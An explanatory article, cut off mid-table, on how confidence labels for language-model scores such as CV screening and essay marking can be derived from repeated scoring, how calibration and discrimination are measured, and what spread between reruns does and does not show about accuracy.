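# Confidence indicators for AI scores: deriving them from repeated scoring and quoted evidence, and how users respond

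## What does a confidence label on an AI score claim?

An AI score is a number or grade that a language model gives to material such as a CV measured against a job description, a pupil's essay, or another model's answer to a question. Some scoring systems also print a confidence label beside the score to show users how far to trust it. The label may be "high", "medium" or "low", a percentage, or a range. Nobody knows the right score when the label appears, so the system has to derive the label from indirect evidence. It can score the same material several times and see whether the results agree, or check that the score is based on words that appear in the material. How well either method works depends on what the label means, and the people who build and read these labels can understand them quite differently.

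### One CV, ten scores

*Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 report by the British charity Privacy International, shows why AI scores need some such label. In January and February 2026, the charity's staff opened employer accounts on free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. They posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using text from the charity's own past job advertisements. Two employees each wrote a plain CV for one of the jobs and submitted it as ten numbered candidates, one to each advertisement. They then submitted all ten copies to a single advertisement. Afterwards they repeated the process with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

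On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when all ten copies went to the same advertisement, so hidden differences between advertisements cannot fully explain the variation. Manatal, which reports a percentage match, looked steadier, with eight of the ten technologist copies scoring 28%. But identical submissions of the technologist CV from ChatGPT scored both 55% and 78% there.

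For a later phase, the testers switched on automatic screening at Talenteria, which was set to reject candidates scoring up to 6, send those scoring 6 to 9 to interview, and put those scoring 9 to 10 forward for an offer. The legal officer's earlier scores fell both above and below 6, and in the new round two of the ten copies scored below 6. The filter left those two unsorted, along with a copy that had scored 7, apparently because of a software fault separate from the spread in the scores.

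Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) did, and its reply describes changes that limit how far the findings apply to later versions of its product. The trial version ran on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation and scored broad headings such as work experience, skills and education. By the time of the reply, the platform had moved to GPT-5 models, drew more specific criteria from each job description, and let recruiters override the score. The company acknowledged that AI evaluation of CVs "may involve some variability" and said that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. That is fair, but a recruiter who sees a score of 5.5 cannot know that another run would have produced 7.23. Ten applications per condition give only a rough idea of how often a candidate gets a low score by chance, and the tests do not show which of the ten scores was right.

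### How a language model arrives at a score

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare material, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) formalises a set-up in which the model's parameters stay fixed, each call combines the rubric with a new piece of material, and a human score for the same material is the reference standard.

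*Taming Variability* (2025) describes a judge that scores short answers to questions. The prompt contains the question, a few acceptable answers and the answer to score. Correctness carries 60% of the weight, faithfulness 20%, completeness 15% and clarity 5%, and three sample answers (one poor, one middling, one good) show how to use the 0–100 scale. The model replies in text, and the software extracts a number from the reply. Most judges that work this way use a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025). A CV judge can work the same way, but Privacy International found no published weights on either platform, so an outsider cannot reconstruct how a score of 7.23 was calculated.

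The number varies because of how the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps. The model computes a raw value $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those values into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that, where the grade belongs in the reply, the raw values are 2.0 for "7", 1.5 for "6" and 0 for "5". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%, so about four runs in ten give a grade other than 7. At a temperature of 0.2, the probability of "7" rises to 92%.

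Repeated runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He ran one request for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The runs differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. That order changes with the number of requests a server is processing together, so an applicant's score can depend very slightly on how busy the server was.

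Rounding usually makes no difference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured almost no effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8. For a judge, rounding therefore matters mostly when the model was already undecided between two grades. Models that reason at length before they answer are more susceptible, because a small early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judges among the workflows that rest on a false assumption of repeatability. Temperature has a larger effect than rounding. In the studies that *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews, judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature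 1.

### Four meanings of "80% confident"

Imagine that the legal officer's CV comes back with a score of 6.4 and the label "80% confident".

On the most modest reading, a confidence label means that the model would give the same score again. A developer can test this without human raters by running the same CV through the same judge many times. The developer has to choose how closely the scores must match, such as to the decimal or within half a point. The result can also go out of date when the version changes, and Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 2,377 student essays, and one newer version marked the same essays 133 points lower on a 1,000-point scale than the version before it.

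A score is reliable if repeated scoring gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the user wants it to measure. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) calls for evidence of both, since a good result on one dataset establishes neither. The London tests include a score that was reliable but not valid. On Talenteria, the technologist CV from ChatGPT scored 4.57 on every run except one, when it scored 4.4. Its scores were higher and much steadier than those of the human-written CV, even though it had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where the degree should have been. Talenteria explained that a CV tailored to the wording of an advertisement contains more matching terms. A label based only on repeatability would have shown high confidence in that score.

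A recruiter could also take "80% confident" to mean that experts would agree with the 6.4. Checking this requires a reference rating, such as the average from several people who know the job and scored the same CV without seeing the AI score. More runs of the model cannot replace that rating. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of the twelve models met a common threshold for repeatability with a single run and the other three with two. Their average marks for one set of 977 essays still differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, and their correlations with the human marks were between .47 and .56. The human marks for those essays came from practice websites that keep no public record of who marked what, which probably lowers the correlations, but the 219-point gap is between the models and does not depend on the human marks.

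With a cutoff at 6, the recruiter may most need to know whether the candidate is on the right side of it. That depends on the score's distance from the cutoff as well as its quality. A 9 can vary by a whole point and stay above the cutoff, but a 6.1 that varies by 0.2 can fall below it. A judge that marks everyone too harshly will also consistently put some people on the wrong side. At a pass mark of 600, one severe model in Sunkavalli's panel wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct its average harshness cut wrongful fails to 10% but resulted in 16% wrongful passes.

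So a claim about the cutoff needs reference decisions, meaning a sample of cases where someone has established which side of the line each belongs on. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested several statistics that don't need them. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every item of a ten-item checklist was known in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. Depending on the pass mark, the model's pass or fail was correct for 90% to 96% of the 180 usable answers. A "dependability index" from educational testing theory, which needs no correct answers, was between 0.52 and 0.74. When Zhu computed the same index on the known correct verdicts, which are 100% accurate by construction, it was still only 0.54 to 0.68, so it does not measure the chance of a correct decision.

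The most ambitious reading of a confidence label is that the candidate would do the job about as well as the score suggests. Only data on how people later perform in the job can support that, and employers rarely have such data for candidates they rejected. Agreement among experts is not enough, because experts can share a mistaken idea of what makes a good legal officer. The *AI in recruitment outcomes report* from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, warns that AI scores which "might have limited scientific validity" can influence recruiters' decisions.

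### Calibration and discrimination

Once a developer has chosen one of these meanings, they can mark each labelled score in a test set as right or wrong by that meaning and check the label as a forecast. Calibration is the match between the stated confidence and how often the scores are right, so 80% of the scores labelled 80% should be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a whole population of predictions. If the labels are calibrated, an 80% label on one applicant's score means that the score belongs to a group in which 80% are right, but it doesn't show whether that particular score is right.

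Discrimination is how well the label ranks right scores above wrong ones, whatever percentages it uses. A label can be perfectly calibrated and still not discriminate. For example, if 60% of a system's scores are right and it prints "60%" beside every score, a recruiter can't tell from the label which scores to double-check.

Take ten CV scores, and count a score as right if it falls within half a point of the experts' average.

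| Label | Scores with this label | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ scores into groups $B_m$ with similar labels. It takes the gap between average label and share right in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

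Here that is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, where lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the result depends on how the groups are chosen, which papers seldom justify.

The Brier score works on individual cases. It is the mean squared distance between the label $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right score and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

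The four right scores labeled 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. In the group labeled 60%, the two right scores contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. If all ten scores were labeled 60%, the ECE would drop to zero, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.24 because the labels would no longer distinguish the more accurate group from the less accurate one. If the original labels were changed to 80% and 40%, the ECE would also be zero, and the Brier score would improve to 0.20.

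The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong case are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.71, both before and after the change to 80% and 40%, because the order of the labels is the same. If every label is "60%", AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

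### How much a label lets through

Many employers would use confidence labels to save work, accepting high-confidence scores automatically, whether the scores are high or low, and having a person review the rest. The developer can show the results on an error-coverage curve, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls a risk-coverage curve. It plots the error rate among automatically accepted cases against the share of cases accepted. In the ten-CV example, accepting only the scores labelled 90% covers half the cases with a 20% error rate, while accepting every score raises the error rate to 40%. If the labels are useful, the curve starts low and rises as lower-confidence cases are added, whereas uninformative labels produce a flat curve.

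Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show that a confidence signal with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) can be less useful for deciding which answers to accept. They gave a two-billion-parameter model 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension, and it answered 81% correctly. When the model stated the probability that its own answer was right, the ECE was a respectable 0.07. But the stated probabilities clustered on a few values near the average, and no threshold on them produced a set of answers that was 90% correct. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but could accept 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy. On six datasets not used to train the classifier, it could accept 21%.

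The model is tiny by current standards, and a stronger one might well report its own confidence better. But with any model, relabelling can only correct the accuracy a label states. If scores labelled 90% are right 80% of the time, a developer can relabel them as 80%, but that won't separate the right scores from the wrong ones, because they all carry the same label.

### One score or an average

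A label such as "6.4 ± 0.1" could describe one person's score or an average over many people, and the range around an average is much easier to narrow. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reports ranges around averages. It used GPT-4o mini to judge 200 items per task, ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals around the average results were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones.

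Averages are this steady because errors on different items partly cancel, so the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If repeated scores of a single CV have a standard deviation of half a point, the average over 200 CVs has a standard deviation of only about 0.5/√200, or 0.04 of a point. An individual applicant's score still shifts by about half a point from run to run, even when the vendor knows the average precisely.

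## How is a confidence signal computed from repeated scores?

To measure how much an applicant's score varies, the developer fixes the prompt, rubric, model version and temperature, then has the judge score the same CV $K$ times. One or more statistics summarise the spread of the $K$ scores, and a rule converts them into a confidence label. Each run has to start in a new conversation so that earlier scores can't influence it. The developer also has to switch off any response cache, because otherwise the system may keep returning its first answer and the agreement will look perfect.

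### Summarising the spread

Let $p_v$ be the share of the $K$ runs that gave the score $v$. Sampling agreement is the share of the most common score:

$$A = \max_v p_v$$

Entropy takes the other scores into account as well:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The entropy of the scores is zero when all the runs give the same score, and it rises as the scores spread over more values. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the maximum on a five-level rubric is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats.

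Agreement and entropy ignore how far apart the scores are. The standard deviation $s$ measures this, and the standard error (SE) follows from it:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar{x})^2} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score from run $k$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $K$ runs. The standard deviation estimates how far a single run's score typically is from the long-run average, so a system that shows the score from one run should base its range on it. A system that shows the mean should use the standard error, which estimates how far the mean of $K$ runs typically is from that average.

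If a cutoff $c$ decides what happens to the applicant, the developer can also count the share of runs that reach it:

$$q = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{k : x_k \ge c\}$$

The rest, $1-q$, fall below.

Suppose a judge marks an applicant's relevant experience on a five-level rubric, and ten runs give 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4. Eight of the ten are 4s, so agreement is 0.80. The entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1)$, or 0.64 nats.

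Ten runs are a small sample, so the 0.80 is itself uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works reasonably well in small samples, is

$$\frac{A + \frac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{K}+\frac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{K}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so the judge might give this CV a 4 anywhere from about half the time to more than nine times in ten. With 100 runs and the same 80% agreement, the interval would be 0.71 to 0.87.

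Small samples also make agreement look too high, because agreement is measured against whichever score happens to come up most often. A judge that is evenly split between two scores has a true agreement of 0.50, but its measured agreement will average 0.75 over three runs and 0.62 over ten.

It helps to compute more than one of these statistics. If the ten runs had given eight 4s and two 1s, agreement would still be 0.80, but entropy would fall to 0.50 nats, suggesting a more certain score even though two runs put the CV on the bottom level. The standard deviation would reflect the wider spread, rising from 0.47 to 1.26.

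### A small spread next to a cutoff

Now suppose the judge gives an overall score out of 10, and applicants need at least a 6. Ten runs on one CV give 5.8, 6.1, 6.3, 5.9, 6.2, 6.0, 6.4, 5.7, 6.1 and 6.5. The mean is 6.1 and the standard deviation is only 0.26, but three of the ten runs fall below the cutoff. Four would fail if applicants needed more than a 6.

| | Rubric levels | Scores out of 10 |
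|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 0.64 nats | 2.16 nats |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Standard error | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Runs at or above the cutoff | 9 of 10 (cutoff 4) | 7 of 10 (cutoff 6) |

The agreement of 0.20 means little, because the scores have decimals and few runs match exactly. Rounding to whole points turns nine of the ten scores into a 6 and raises agreement to 0.90. That figure doesn't help a recruiter either, because rounding merges scores from both sides of the cutoff.

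The decision is uncertain because the mean is only 0.1, or 0.39 standard deviations, above the cutoff of 6. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 35% of runs will fall below the cutoff. With the same spread around a mean of 6.6, only about 1% would.

Using the mean of the ten runs helps, but it doesn't settle this case, because the 95% interval for the long-run average is 5.9 to 6.3, which includes the cutoff of 6. Excluding 6 would take about 26 runs, assuming the mean and standard deviation stayed the same. It would then be fairly certain that the long-run average is above 6, but roughly a third of single runs would still fail the applicant.

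The rule that produces the label has to match the decision. This CV gets a "high" label if "high" means a standard deviation below 0.3, but not if it means that at least nine of ten runs fall on the same side of the cutoff. These thresholds are arbitrary until the developer checks them against reference ratings.

### How much scores vary in practice

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on candidate screening. The study scored 572 CVs from 11 occupations in seven separate runs, comparing each CV with one job description for its occupation. Four models answered seven rubric questions, and ordinary code combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Two of them, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are OpenAI language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers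 and write no text.

| Model | Score agreement (ICC) | Standard deviation per CV | Fit/not-fit labels that flipped | Top-five CVs that dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.942 | 4.11 | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.987 | 1.43 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A flip is a label that differs from the CV's most common label over the seven runs. The cutoff between "fit" and "not fit" is 50. For the last column, the researchers averaged each CV's seven scores to get a reference top five for each job, then counted how many of those CVs dropped out in a single run. With GPT-6 Luna, an average of about 1.5 of the five dropped out. Luna's scores were stable by the usual standard, but in a pool of 41 to 65 applicants, those around fifth place can have very similar scores. The language models also had to choose one whole level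 per rubric question, which produced more ties.

The flip rate depends on the applicants as well as the model. When the researchers moved the cutoff through every whole number from 5 to 95, flips were most common at cutoffs close to many CVs' scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern when it ran JEV five times over a set of graded chemistry answers. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where JEV's average probability of a "met" verdict was between 0.4 and 0.6. The 5.6% flip rate over all applicants therefore averages a large risk for a few applicants near the cutoff with almost no risk for most others.

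The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the usual measure of score agreement. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between CVs:

$$\text{ICC} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between CVs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between CVs}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between runs}}}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a poor guide to how consistently a model scores any one CV. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), an audit of free chatbots, tested 13 model versions from eight providers on CVs for three jobs, with three runs per model, each in a fresh chat. Ten of the 13 had an ICC of at least 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest, at 0.950, but its scores for an underqualified applicant's anonymised CV had a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Its standard deviation for a strong finance CV was 0.8 points.

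Grok 3 had the opposite problem. It gave 92 to the anonymised CVs for all three jobs in every run, while experienced recruiters had given them average scores of 76, 55 and 33. Its scores differed so little between applicants that even small changes between runs were large by comparison, so its ICC over all the CVs was 0.083, the lowest in the audit. A confidence label based only on spread would have been "high" for those 92s, as it would for the steady 4.57 on Talenteria.

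Webster also found that scores drifted. In 13 of the 39 combinations of model and job, the three runs differed by more than chance would explain. OpenAI's o4-mini scored the finance CVs 7.7 points lower in the third run than in the first. The runs took place in successive batches, so ten runs sent within the same minute might well not show such a drift.

Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) conclude in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* that a single scoring run is sufficient. Using their company's platform, they had GPT-4.1 predict from baseball fans' comments the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the day. Over three runs on 11,020 comments, any two runs gave the same score 87% of the time and were within one point 99.9% of the time. A single run is reasonable for tracking average satisfaction, but only 80.9% of the comments got the same score in all three runs, and a confidence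 label is meant to flag the other 19.1%. A one-point difference can also move a whole-number score across a cutoff.

Other judges have been much less steady. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 open-weight judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The best judges gave their own most common rating in 70% to 80% of runs, and the weakest in 40% to 50%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 87% for baseball fans, which is the share of pairs of runs that matched. In the rubric example, the judge gives its most common score 80% of the time, but two new runs would match only 66% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2$).

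Individual yes-or-no decisions can also change between runs while the averages stay steady. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records for a literature review in two identical runs. The runs kept similar numbers of records and had similar accuracy, but their decisions differed on 94 records. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 passed in only one run. Keeping every record that passed at least once would have recovered 276 of the 316, but people would have had more records to read.

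### What reruns reveal, and what temperature does to them

When only the random draws change, the spread of scores shows one model's uncertainty for one prompt and one version of the material. The temperature setting affects how much of that uncertainty appears. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 answers at three temperatures. The average standard deviation was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, although the judge's mean scores ranked the answers equally well at all three. A threshold for "high" confidence set at one temperature therefore won't carry over to another.

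The signal mostly disappears at temperature zero. The judge that had a 57% probability of writing "7" at a temperature of 1 writes it almost every time at zero, so agreement is close to perfect despite the model's considerable uncertainty. Sunkavalli scored essays at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that the higher setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between reruns, depending on the judge, but hardly changed how harsh each judge was on average.

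Besides the effect of server load on rounding, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives another reason why some variation remains at zero: mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The amount that remains differs between models:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut verdict flips from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.
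- *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) marked 15 bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. The average standard deviation was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

The 0.00 shows only that the model repeats itself at that setting. Developers can't always choose the temperature, since the OpenAI reasoning models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested accept only the default.

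### Varying the prompt or the CV

A developer can also reword the prompt between runs to see whether the score depends on an arbitrary choice of phrasing. Scores can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the developer needs unchanged reruns for comparison. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) did this with the judge from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers to difficult prompts. An unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the individual outcomes, though the overall score moved by only about a point. Compared with that rerun, telling the judge to put accuracy first changed an extra 6.7% of outcomes, describing the task as coding assistance changed an extra 3.8%, and having the judge return only a label changed an extra 28.2%.

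The effect of rewording a rubric can differ between languages. Sunkavalli paraphrased the essay rubrics and compared how the judges ranked from harshest to most lenient before and after. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the match was .89 for the Portuguese rubric and .56 for the English one, a difference that reruns with a fixed prompt would not have revealed.

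The same applicant can also present the same facts in different ways. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and a version with layout damage typical of file conversion. Automatic checks removed versions that had changed the facts. Small open-weight models then scored each CV separately. Changing the presentation changed which of two applicants scored higher in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

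Those rates probably overstate the risk to a clearly stronger applicant, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design and a change from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a flip. The researchers also don't report how often unchanged reruns flipped, and the models had at most eight billion parameters. Even so, presentation can matter a lot when reruns show no variation. Laya gave identical scores in all seven runs of the November 2026 study, but adding one line with a name or demographic detail to a CV pushed between 11.8% and 23.5% of shortlisted applicants out of the top five.

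To turn this into a confidence signal, a system could score several rewritten versions of each CV and measure the spread. It would have to check that the rewriting hadn't added or removed any qualifications. The spread would show how much the score depends on style, but the same model, with the same tendencies, would still be scoring every version.

### Using a panel of models

Scoring the CV with several models shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, each judge scored the 977 Portuguese essays three times on the 1,000-point scale, so we can compare the differences between judges with the variation between reruns.

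| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay questions | 60.2% | 121 points |
| Some judges being harsher overall | 16.7% | 64 points |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% | 59 points |
| Judges being harsher on particular questions | 1.0% | 16 points |
| Reruns of the same judge | 7.8% | 43 points |

Rerunning one judge measures only the variance in the last row, which is about a fifth of the variance that comes from the scoring. Averaging those reruns can't remove the rest. By these figures, a single run from a randomly chosen judge has a standard deviation of 98 points around the score that a very large panel would give. Averaging ten runs from that judge lowers it only to 89. Averaging one run from each of ten judges would lower it to 31, if the judges differ as independently as the calculation assumes.

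Before the spread of a panel's scores can serve as a confidence signal, it must be corrected for how harsh each judge is. Suppose three judges give a CV 5, 6 and 7, and these are also their average scores across all applicants. The judges agree that this applicant is average and differ only in harshness. Without a correction, that difference would give nearly every CV a "low" confidence label. The developer can take each judge's average score, over all applicants or a fixed set of CVs, and subtract it from that judge's score for this CV. The spread of the results then measures how much the judges disagree about this applicant.

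Such differences also appeared in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), where several OpenAI models judged the same CVs on content, structure and language. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average scores, GPT-5.2 and o3 were more conservative, and the models' final judgements showed limited agreement. The researchers used this variety to imitate disagreement between recruiters, but the spread among models may not match the spread among people.

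The main weakness of a panel is that its models can share a mistake. If they all overrate polished prose, for example, they will agree on a score that is too high. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which four models agreed with one another far more than with human markers. Another study it reviews found that combining models did not by itself remove bias, but that pairing two models with opposite biases improved the results. A developer building a panel should therefore look for models that make different errors. Several versions from one provider may add little.

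### Paying for more runs where they matter

Scoring each CV ten times can be cheap for a single vacancy. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report, scoring 1,000 CVs once costs $0.79 with GPT-6 Luna and $9.65 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so ten runs would cost about $8 with Luna or $97 with Sol. A call takes around ten seconds with Luna and seven with Sol, but the system can send many calls at once. The cost matters more for a platform that handles millions of applications or runs a panel of expensive models.

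Some models offer a shortcut, because they reveal the probability of each possible next token. Girrbach and colleagues asked judges to reply with a rating alone and computed a probability-weighted average from a single pass:

$$S = \sum_{v} v \, p(v \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the probabilities of scores 7, 6 and 5 are 57%, 35% and 8%, the weighted average is about 6.5. The same probabilities give the entropy and the expected agreement without any sampling. Token probabilities work less well for a judge that reasons before it scores, because the reasoning may have committed the model to one answer by the time it reaches the grade, and a second run might have reasoned differently. The GPT-6 models in the CV study don't provide token probabilities.

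Otherwise, a developer can save money by giving most of the runs to the CVs whose scores vary most. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, work out how to divide a fixed budget so that the largest error in any item's average score is as small as possible. If the variances $\sigma_i^2$ are known, the rule is to send the next run to the item with the highest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of runs it has had so far. From a total budget of $B$ runs, each item ends up with about

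$$n_i \approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose the scores of three CVs have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and the budget is 30 runs. Giving each CV ten runs leaves standard errors of 0.03, 0.16 and 0.32. The rule gives them roughly 1, 6 and 23 runs, for standard errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.21. The first CV's score becomes less precise but is still the most precise of the three, and the largest standard error falls by a third. The rule would bring no gain if all the CVs' scores varied equally.

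The variances are not known in advance, so the researchers' method starts with the same number of runs for every item and uses the scores to estimate each item's variance. It then applies the rule to an upper estimate of each variance, because an item whose first few scores happen to match would otherwise appear to have no variance and get no more runs.

They tested the method on 1,000 chatbot answers by drawing from 30 stored ratings of each. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness with 50,000 runs, the worst error was 0.41 if the runs were split evenly and 0.27 with their method. An even split of 100,000 runs gave 0.29, so the method needed about half as many runs to reach a similar error. However, 50,000 runs is an average of 50 per answer, and the opening phase alone used about 20. A developer limited to ten runs per CV would have to shorten that phase, and variance estimates from very few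 runs are poor. If scores follow a normal curve, a standard deviation estimated from three runs will be less than half its true value about 22% of the time.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and different variances on each item. In both versions, the aim is an accurate average for every item. A recruiter with a cutoff only needs to know whether each CV falls above or below it, so there's little reason to score a CV 20 more times if its scores vary between 8 and 9 and the cutoff is 6.

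A screening system could instead score every CV a few times, stop where the scores are well clear of the cutoff, and spend the remaining runs on the close cases. It should check the scores' distance from the cutoff as well as the verdicts, because a few runs can agree by chance. If a CV passes in 70% of runs, the first three runs will all give the same verdict 37% of the time, and in a small share of those cases that verdict will be a fail.

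## Does agreement between repeated scores mean the score is right?

Ten runs on one CV show how far the judge's scores are from each other. A recruiter needs to know how far they are from the right score. Let $X$ be the score from a single run, $\mu$ the judge's long-run average for this CV, and $r$ the reference rating. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$E\big[(X-r)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\mu-r)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(X-\mu)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

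To derive this, write $X-r$ as $(X-\mu)+(\mu-r)$ and square it. The cross term $2(\mu-r)(X-\mu)$ disappears on average, because $X-\mu$ averages zero.

A developer can estimate the variance from reruns alone, but not the bias, however many reruns there are, because the bias depends on $r$. Suppose the experts give a CV 5 and a judge gives it 8 every time. The spread is zero, but the error is 3 and the squared error is 9. Another judge's runs average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1, so its expected squared error is 0.04 + 1, or 1.04. The second judge is much closer to the experts, yet a label based on spread would show higher confidence in the first. Averaging ten runs cuts the second judge's expected squared error to 0.14 and leaves the first judge's at 9. Grok 3's constant 92s in Webster's audit were the same kind of error as the first judge's.

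Spread can still be a useful warning if a judge tends to be less accurate on the CVs where its scores vary more. That is plausible, since a confusing CV could make scores both inconsistent and inaccurate, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Most researchers who have tested this used exam questions, which have known right answers.

### 265,000 answers to exam questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had run for an assignment. The students asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, collecting 265,000 answers in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Ding took the most common of the 50 answers as the model's answer and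 checked whether it was more likely to be correct when more of the 50 agreed.

It did, but weakly. Over twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match in order. It never exceeded 0.38 on the science questions. The model that agreed with itself most had the weakest correlation there:

| Model (science questions) | Average agreement | Answers right | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong | Rank correlation |
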